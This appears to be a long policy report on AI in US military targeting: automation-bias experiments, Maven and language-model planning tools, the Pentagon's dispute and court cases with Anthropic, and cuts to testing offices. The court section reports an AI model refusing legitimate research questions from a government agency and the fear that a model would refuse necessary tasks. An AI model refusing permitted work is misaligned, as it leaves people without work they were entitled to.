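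The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. That figure is probably much too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved an AI, so 236 cadets would produce about 520 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 the study reports. The study therefore seems to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The same method makes the error rate for wrong advice look slightly low, because a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake had no reason to switch.

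### When people can check for themselves

In other experiments, participants relied on the advice anywhere from very heavily to almost not at all, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether they could check it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports heavy reliance on a machine's advice, even though the advice was random. Its first experiment put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A talking robot then gave its randomised opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 per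 cent, close to chance.

Participants could think for as long as they liked but could not look at the symbol again. On average they were only 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident than those who kept their answers. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real target identification, but it does show how people may behave when they cannot recheck the evidence and their only second opinion comes from a machine.

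In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found, by contrast, that labels like those a computer-vision model puts on objects made no statistically significant difference in an experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. They controlled a remote gun and had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels, some of them deliberately wrong, and others had none.

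The cadets could see the object for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect. But accurate labels did not measurably help the cadets, even though they had room to improve. For the clearer version of one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that they correctly shot more than nine times in ten when the stranger carried a rifle, but wrongly shot about seven times in ten when the stranger carried a camera.

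The largest military experiment also found distrust of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the explanations also led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

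This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because the study compared how willing they were to approve a strike. A reviewer who approved every strike, whoever proposed it, would show no bias towards the machine but would miss all its errors. Rejecting every AI recommendation would stop the bad ones, but the good ones would be lost too. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

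One of the few tests to vary time pressure on working specialists comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessing images with an AI's help showed automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more and seemed to make the bias more damaging where it occurred. But it reduced their overall performance less when they had the AI than when they worked alone. They were reluctant to accept advice, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment.

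An AI can therefore help a hurried team overall and still lead it into particular mistakes. The Air Force assessed its own software favourably after a July 2025 experiment in Las Vegas, described in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (hallucinations are false statements that a language model presents as fact). Officials who run the programme gave this assessment, and they praised the speed and range of options more than the detection of errors.

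### How far a volunteer resembles a targeting cell

A volunteer in an experiment decides alone in seconds, while a targeting cell has specialists, lawyers and a commander, and usually has hours or days for a planned target. Members of the cell can correct each other, though they can also assume that somebody else has checked. Volunteers have less training and no lives depend on their decisions, but they also haven't worked a night shift or watched the same software succeed for six months.

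A long record of accuracy may be the biggest reason people miss a machine's errors. The AI in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, but a useful targeting system would be wrong much less often. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

People also miss things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), reports that targets appear in well under 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage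 checks. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 target folders is in a similar position, although looking for a mistake in a folder is not the same as looking for a tumour or a weapon.

The errors in the aircraft test were also relatively easy to catch. In the easier rounds, the picture itself contained the right answer. The Minab reviewers' material may have contained no contradictions, in which case they would have had to look for evidence outside it. None of these experiments tested whether people do that.

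The experiments also don't show what happens to options the software leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that an AI-generated list can keep a reviewer from seriously considering other targets or the option of not striking. Its example is Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, whose operators reportedly spent little time on each proposal. Kahn and colleagues dispute that reporting. They think that early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the operators were following a policy, and training them to resist automation bias would have changed little.

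### Ten wrong targets in a thousand

Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of those 10 errors miss 2, and reviewers who catch 50 per cent miss 5. These rates are invented because no command has published its own. A tenfold rise in targets is more realistic, since Central Command reported one to GAO.

| Proposed targets | Wrong targets | Missed if reviewers catch 80% | Missed if reviewers catch 50% |
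|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 50 |

The table's figures hold only if reviewers catch the same share of errors when they have ten times as much work. They would have to catch 98 per cent of errors to leave only 2 among 10,000 targets. If the same staff had to hurry and their catch rate fell from 80 to 50 per cent, they would miss 50 errors in 10,000 targets, 25 times as many as the 2 they missed in 1,000.

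More accurate software would help even if it made reviewers less alert. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 of the errors and miss 20. If developers cut the number of wrong targets to 10 and the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only half, they miss 5. Far fewer errors get through, but only because the software improved. If 100 of every 1,000 targets were wrong again in a new theatre, the same reviewers would miss 50 until they noticed the change.

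Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more serious risk than automation bias. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require an army to attack all of them, and armies have often attacked fewer because they couldn't find or strike more. He compares a hypothetical human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day. Reviewers could do their job perfectly and still approve far more destruction than before. He suggests stricter limits on civilian harm for strikes that use such software, but acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and that the software might not lead armies to pursue more targets.

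### What researchers have tested as a remedy

Forced delay on its own has a poor record as a remedy for haste. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and that forcing them to answer more slowly did not work. Those searchers spent the extra time looking at the same image. A delay that lets analysts get a new satellite picture or call someone who knows the site could well do better, because it adds evidence.

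A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers work separately. Having two people search together also failed in Wolfe's experiments. Breast-cancer clinics often have two people read each scan. If two reviewers with separate sources each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 96 per cent, leaving 4 errors among 10,000 targets instead of 20. That is still twice as many errors as one reviewer leaves among 1,000 targets, and it takes 20 times as many reviews.

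**Seeded errors** are known mistakes that managers slip into the work to keep reviewers alert. The evidence on them is mixed. A burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, was the only method that helped Wolfe's searchers, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases did not detect more cancers than double screening. A command would still have good reason to use seeded errors, because it could measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch and replace the invented rates in the table with real ones. It would need a dependable way to remove the false targets before anyone could strike them.

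**Displaying uncertainty** has the most direct support from military experiments, though the effect depends on the user. West Point cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The two figures were almost the same for comparable civilians. But a general warning may cause people to ignore a system altogether, and Dobos and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their result. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work better when they make users verify the output themselves.

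Showing the **age of the data** beside each record would be a more specific warning than a confidence score, because reviewers would know what to check. In the nearest real test, before the Iran campaign, commanders reportedly approved strikes despite alerts that the records were old. A system could instead block a target from moving forward until someone entered newer evidence. Reviewers under pressure might then enter whatever the system would accept, so a command would have to test that rule too.

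ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that such measures come too late, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, and that certification should therefore come before the contract. The comparison of Patriot and Aegis suggests that this goes too far, because the two services got different behaviour from similar machines through training and default settings. ARI's argument is stronger where the interface hides information. Training would not help a reviewer notice that a record was eight years old if the screen showed no date and the reviewer had no other source.

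## Planning tools, language models and the dispute with Anthropic

The experiments on automation bias asked people to judge one aircraft or one strike at a time. Large language models produce longer outputs for staff to judge, such as a summary of 50 reports or a plan for moving ammunition across a region. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work inside Maven on classified networks. In 2026, after a dispute over what the military could use Claude for, the Pentagon replaced it with other companies' models.

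### What language models add to Maven

Maven connects to its language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a software layer. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes several tools that run on it. Maven Threads works on documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio offers assistants that have a command's own information and can operate other software. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build and test their own functions. Another feature helps staff look up the rules for sharing intelligence with allies.

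Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action (alternative ways of carrying out a mission). He said they can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. If computer vision mislabeled a water tank, an assistant could therefore base its advice on that error several steps later.

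Former officials and contractors told the BBC that analysts also gave the models satellite images and drone footage from Maven to identify targets and write summaries for their superiors. Their account appears in *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian news report from Ubiratã Online.

| What staff ask for | A possible error | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
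| An answer to a plain-language question | The search missed a database | Repeat the search by hand |
| A summary of reports | The summary leaves out the one report that disagrees | Read the reports |
| A draft course of action | The draft assumes a bridge is open | Check each assumption and look for alternatives |
| A task with several steps | A mistake in step two carries into steps three to six | Go through a record of every step |

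Most of these checks use up some of the time the model saved. Nobody can tell from a summary alone what it leaves out.

Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an October 2026 television interview that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, that would be a drop from four person-hours per strike to about 14 seconds.

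Sankar sells the software, and he may have meant only assembling the plan, with vetting and legal review done separately. But 14 seconds is not enough to read a target folder, so the single planner can't be the one checking the targets.

### GenAI.mil and the January 2026 strategy

Staff who do not use Maven can still use language models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools on unclassified networks. It began with Google's Gemini, and by September 2026 it also offered tools from OpenAI and xAI, Defense One reports.

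It is unclear how much the commands benefit from GenAI.mil. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes a Navy photograph from July of instructors at Pearl Harbor teaching sailors of the Pacific Fleet, part of Indo-Pacific Command, to build AI agents. But an official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to their inbox. The official also said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The portal may offer different functions to different users, or the training may cover functions that most users do not yet have.

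Another official refuses to meet with staff who haven't run their work through AI at least once. The rule should quickly teach staff to use AI, but it leaves the office with no drafts written without AI for comparison.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy would greatly expand the military's use of agents. One project, Agent Network, is to build agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and another is to automate office work. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced which commands, if any, use Agent Network in operations. The strategy also sets a target of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them.

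### Thunderforge

Commands had a planning project of this kind before the strategy. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for **Thunderforge**, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first. Their planners would use language models and agents to draft plans, and simulations to see how the plans might turn out.

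Thunderforge appears to still be a prototype. The Pentagon has not publicly announced a production contract for it or a decision, like the one on Maven, to make it a program of record. Work on it may continue out of public view, or Maven may be taking over the job. Palantir's documents already list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities.

### The Air Force's planning trials

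The Air Force has published numbers on machine-made plans from a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, software teams work beside military operators, and the organisers compare crews with and without the software.

In the second trial, the July 2025 experiment in Las Vegas, six companies and one Air Force team used their programs to match weapons to targets. The Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' programs produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

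That is about 300 solutions per problem. A commander who spent one minute on each would need five hours, so in practice the software would have to rank them and the commander would see the top few. The quality of the ranking then matters more than the number of options, and the Air Force's figures do not measure it.

A third trial later in 2025 measured the quality of solutions. Crews without the software took about 19 minutes, and the Air Force judged 48 per cent of their solutions viable and tactically valid. The best program was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of its solutions met that standard. This impressive result casts doubt on the assumption that people's own plans are a safe standard. But the trial compared the best of several programs with people in general, which overstates the software's advantage unless a command can be sure of buying the best one. The Air Force also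 ran the trials, set the problems and judged the answers. After one of the 2025 trials, a Space Force general who worked on the programme warned that the machine's plans were not all completely viable and that people would still have to review them.

### Uses beyond targeting

In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) look for other work where software could save as much labour as it did in the Scarlet Dragon targeting cell. They develop two cases.

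Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's first case is ammunition. Maven helps the Army's artillery fire faster, so batteries run out of shells sooner. Someone must then work out who will run short, which stocks are nearest and how to move them. The second case is the air tasking cycle, in which an air headquarters chooses targets, matches weapons and aircraft to them, and issues a daily order to the crews. The cycle starts 72 hours before the aircraft fly. They think software could shorten it considerably and reduce the number of people it needs, which would let aircraft respond to events they now miss.

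The proposed tools don't exist, so the gains are forecasts. The study also relies on the Scarlet Dragon comparison, which did not cover accuracy. It is more useful on the obstacles. Much of the data is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think getting at it is harder than writing the software.

The Minab strike is some evidence for making data easier to access, since the analyst's remark about the school never reached the official database. But connected data also spreads errors further. When a battalion's spreadsheet is out of date, its staff may know which column to ignore, but a planner 500 kilometres away using an AI summary probably won't.

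A shorter air tasking cycle involves a similar tradeoff. Some of the 72 hours goes to copying and reformatting, which could be cut without loss. The rest includes time for a weather report to change, a crew to ask an awkward question or a lawyer to reread the list. A command shortening the cycle would want to know which hours it was removing.

### Why a plan is harder to check than a detection

An analyst can check the label "radar" against the picture beside it. The analyst may still get it wrong, but there is a right answer, and someone could find it the same day by sending a drone.

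A plan to resupply an artillery battalion by road might assume that a bridge can carry the trucks, that the depot holds the shells its records list, that the battalion will fire 400 rounds a day, and that the enemy won't cut the road on the second night. The staff can check the bridge and the depot, but they can't look up what the enemy will do, which also partly determines how much the battalion fires. If a plan rests on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67 per cent. A reviewer who checks a sample of five will probably find nothing wrong.

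Plans are also hard to evaluate afterwards. Testers can calculate an error rate for labels by comparing them with the truth, but a plan's outcome depends partly on luck, so it is an unreliable guide to whether the plan was sensible. There is also no record of a better plan that nobody proposed, and reviewers who start from a finished draft are less likely to think of one. Language models make this slightly worse because their prose is equally smooth whether a sentence is based on three reports or none.

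Software can help with part of the job. A program can check fuel, distances and timings more reliably than a tired officer can, and a second model can list a plan's assumptions for people to debate. Planners usually have more time than a crew facing a missile, and they can change a plan once it starts to go wrong. Staffs have also long tested human plans by playing them through against colleagues who act as the enemy. These checks work no matter who or what drafted the plan, but they take hours or days, and the main selling point of AI planning tools is that they produce a plan in minutes.

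### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic became the first company to run a leading language model there. The military used a special version, Claude Gov, whose terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

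The Pentagon initially accepted those limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The disagreement began that autumn, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

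Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. These threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

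Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The attack on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

### What each side argued

The Pentagon's simplest argument is that elected leaders and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and a software company should not be able to add its own rules. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," MeriTalk reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, added a practical complaint. He told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to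 call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, a call no commander would want to depend on during an attack.

In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael also argued that Claude itself was a danger, because Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, and because a language model is a black box that might contain hidden biases. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a tool it depends on.

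Anthropic presented its limits as a judgement about its product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful only because Congress had not yet considered it. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

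The evidence on remote control favours Anthropic. The company can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed it, and it can't see what users type. The government offered nothing to contradict this, and it conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

The worry about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. Training shapes what a model will refuse to do, and those refusals remain when the model is used on a classified network. A refusal affects a staff officer the same way whether it comes from a contract or from training. But every other company's model also has refusals shaped by training, so this is an argument for testing all of them and keeping more than one available. Michael himself told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

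### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the laws governing the military | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
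| Free speech | The government retaliated unlawfully | No violation |
| Outcome | Anthropic won almost every claim | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes but had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic would. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei about contract terms on 4 March, saying "I think we are very close here," two days after his memo called the company an unacceptable threat.

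The appeals court, which had refused in April to suspend the ban during a war, accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. But the majority wrote that the risk under the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says they relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms.

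That agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If so, the first piece is weak evidence about Maven. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that Claude Gov lacks, and that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is still an example of a model refusing legitimate government work, which was the majority's concern.

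Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On the majority's reading, a supplier that states its limits openly can lose all its military business, including work for other contractors, so the next supplier may decide not to voice its doubts.

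Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, while other agencies and the contractors' civilian customers may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive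 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Which models replaced Claude

Michael told reporters on 10 September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" and that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had also moved. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline had passed on 1 September. Sankar said in October that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models that anyone may download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael named ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as models used on Maven.

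The BBC's sources gave a later date, saying the military was still using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations related to Iran until about the end of September. Michael may have been right about Maven if that work ran on other systems, but the sources also described Claude as deeply built into Maven. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown told the BBC that removing a model from a larger system is difficult and slow. The public record therefore doesn't establish which model a Central Command analyst was using on a given day that summer, which anyone investigating a strike from those months would need to know.

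### Should a supplier's terms limit military use?

Anthropic's two limits had little to do with how commands use Maven to choose targets. The limit on autonomous weapons did not apply because a person orders each strike, and the limit on surveillance covered only Americans. Claude could help draft a target list for Iran under both the old and new terms. Even if Anthropic had won every argument, the staff reviewing the Minab school would have had the same software and the same out-of-date record.

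The limits were also hard to enforce because they existed only in a contract and the company couldn't see how the military used the model. According to Clubic, Amodei said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike. A supplier that can't see how its model is used can't supervise that use, though it can refuse to sell or complain when it hears of a breach.

Such contract terms still have value. The people who trained a model know more than most buyers about where it fails, and a manufacturer that says its product isn't fit for a purpose is giving useful information, even when the customer dislikes it. Directive 3000.09 already covers autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking anyone outside the department, whereas changing a contract requires the other party's agreement.

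The objection about authority is still serious, because a company answers to its owners. Its limits could be unwise, and a different company might forbid something the country badly needs. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have more authority if Congress set them, and they would then bind every supplier. Until Congress does, a reasonable arrangement would let a company state its limits before signing and let the Pentagon buy elsewhere if it can't accept them. The military would not have to ask the company for permission during an operation. Anthropic and the Pentagon both say they accept most of this. The courts are deciding whether the Pentagon may also exclude Anthropic from other firms' military work.

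### Who retests the system when the model changes?

To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one entirely, because it can't patch a deployed model like ordinary software. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new model's security and behaviour before approving it for operations. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests.

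The replacements presumably went through something similar, though officials have not described it. Michael told Vincent that the change had "been great", that people on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was far faster than either. He gave no error rates, and he is not a neutral judge, since he wrote the memo against Anthropic and oversees Maven.

Testing a model by itself isn't enough, either. In Maven, a model works with particular databases, instructions and tools, and with people who have got used to it. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 50 of 1,000 test questions wrongly but share only 20 of those errors. Their scores are the same, but the new model gets 30 questions wrong where staff have learned to trust the software. Staff will also keep double-checking 30 answers that are now right.

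Detecting a small difference in error rates takes many test questions. If the old model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the new one 2 per cent, twice as many errors will reach the staff, but a week of favourable comments from users would not reveal the increase. A tester would need about 2,300 questions for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

The software that checks for errors may need retesting too. Sankar said Palantir has added AI agents to check a step in targeting that the company doesn't manage. If those agents run on a language model, changing the model changes how many mistakes they catch, so earlier tests are out of date.

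It is unclear who is responsible for all this. The model's maker sees neither the prompts nor the mistakes. Palantir knows the software but has said it isn't responsible for the data. The CDAO is under orders to field new models quickly, and the independent testing office has fewer people to check them. The commands know their terrain and records best, but few have people trained to measure a model's errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that the CDAO pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. Such a team could collect a few thousand questions from the command's past work, have people determine the correct answers, and test each new model on the questions inside Maven before the staff depend on it.

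## Cuts to independent testing and civilian-protection staff

Five groups outside the targeting teams had some part in checking Maven or the strikes it supports, but none could stop a strike.

| Group | What it could require or hold up | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office | An acceptable test plan for each programme it oversees; its report before a major weapon goes into full production | Evaluations and an annual report to Congress |
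| The CDAO's testing and responsible-AI teams | Tests of the CDAO's own programmes, if its chief supported them | Guidance and testing tools |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Nothing, since it trained and advised the commands | An annual report and lessons from past strikes |
| Civilian-harm teams in the commands | Nothing, though they could challenge a target before the commander decided | Findings, through the Pentagon's casualty reports |
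| Inspector general | A written reply to each recommendation | Evaluations, unless classified |

The Pentagon has cut DOT&E and both civilian-protection groups heavily since early 2025. Staff numbers for the CDAO's two teams don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether those teams have shrunk. Either way, they now work for the office that has to deliver Maven. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes Cameron Stanley's appointment to lead that office as part of a drive to clear obstacles to AI.

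### DOT&E before and after May 2025

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because the services weren't testing weapons properly and lawmakers weren't getting the results. The services still run most tests, but DOT&E approves their test plans and sends its own evaluation to Congress and the defense secretary.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work the law didn't require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, though its leaders could ask to keep particular contractors.

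GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones, in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. For some months, the office had only about a third as many civilian posts as in May. The cut is usually described as "by about half", which fits the total in Hegseth's order and the number of civilian posts in January.

DOT&E also shortened the list of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly by merging entries. Even so, its workload rose from about three programmes per civilian post to almost four. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach the forces with undocumented faults. Stopping one support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

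### No public evaluation of Maven

DOT&E does not appear to have published an evaluation of Maven, though it may have written a classified one. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an article on an older command-and-control system and one on the Tomahawk, the missile that hit the Minab school, but none on Maven.

DOT&E oversees programmes that exceed a cost threshold, attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or enable a critical combat mission. Maven meets at least the last two criteria. Congress can also ask DOT&E for a report. In fiscal 2025 the office sent Senate appropriators two reports on Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network.

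Central Command was using Maven in real strikes by February 2024, more than a year before Hegseth's order, and DOT&E apparently published nothing on the system while the office was still fully staffed. The cuts therefore don't explain the lack of public reporting on Maven, but they did make it harder for the office to start.

DOT&E's record on other systems suggests how useful an evaluation might be. Over the nine years to 2024, it judged 89 of 167 systems operationally effective. It gave the rest a lower rating, although developers and the services had generally already tested them. In fiscal 2025 it judged four of 11 systems effective, but 11 systems are too few to show a trend.

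On AI, DOT&E mostly describes what testers need, including better facilities and diagnostics built into software to catch faults early. It also wants to recruit and keep more AI specialists, which is hard while it is losing half its posts. It stresses measuring a system's usability and the work and frustration it causes, and writes that surveys are often the only way to do so. Surveys can identify a confusing screen, but they can't measure how often users accept a wrong label, because users don't notice those mistakes.

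### Testing software that changes every week

DOT&E can test a missile over several months and expect the services to fire much the same missile afterwards. If developers update Maven every week, they will have replaced the tested version before DOT&E publishes its report, so testing has to continue for as long as commands use the software.

The Pentagon had some guidance on testing AI before Feinberg promised standards for Maven. Its developmental testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. The same office issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. Neither document shows that anyone has applied the guidance to Maven.

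Testers would run every new version on a **fixed test set**, a collection of images and records whose correct answers they know, and count wrong labels and missed objects separately. If each weekly update made the software a tenth of a percentage point less accurate, a weekly test would probably miss the change, but after a year the software would be about five points worse. Testers therefore need to compare each version with the original as well as with the previous week's. They also need to hide the answers from the developers and regularly replace some of the test items, or the developers may improve the score without improving the software.

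Testers need more than one overall accuracy score, because Maven's models have done much worse in some landscapes than in others. If nine-tenths of the test pictures show desert and the rest show jungle, software that is right 90 per cent of the time in desert and 30 per cent of the time in jungle will score 84 per cent, which would greatly overstate how well it works in Indo-Pacific Command's jungles. Six regions, four seasons and ten kinds of object make 240 combinations, and testers could measure accuracy in each to within about ten percentage points by using 100 pictures. An analyst spending five minutes on each picture could label all 24,000 in roughly a working year, but establishing what some of them really show would take much longer.

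A short test would be enough before a routine release, with the full test kept for a new detection model, language model, data source or ranking rule. The command should also keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. In a report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon test new systems repeatedly, involve testers from the start and keep collecting users' views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

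Override logs record each recommendation, what the user did with it and how long the user took. An override rate of 2 per cent could mean that the software is nearly always right or that users accept almost anything. Auditors have to check some of the accepted recommendations to find out which.

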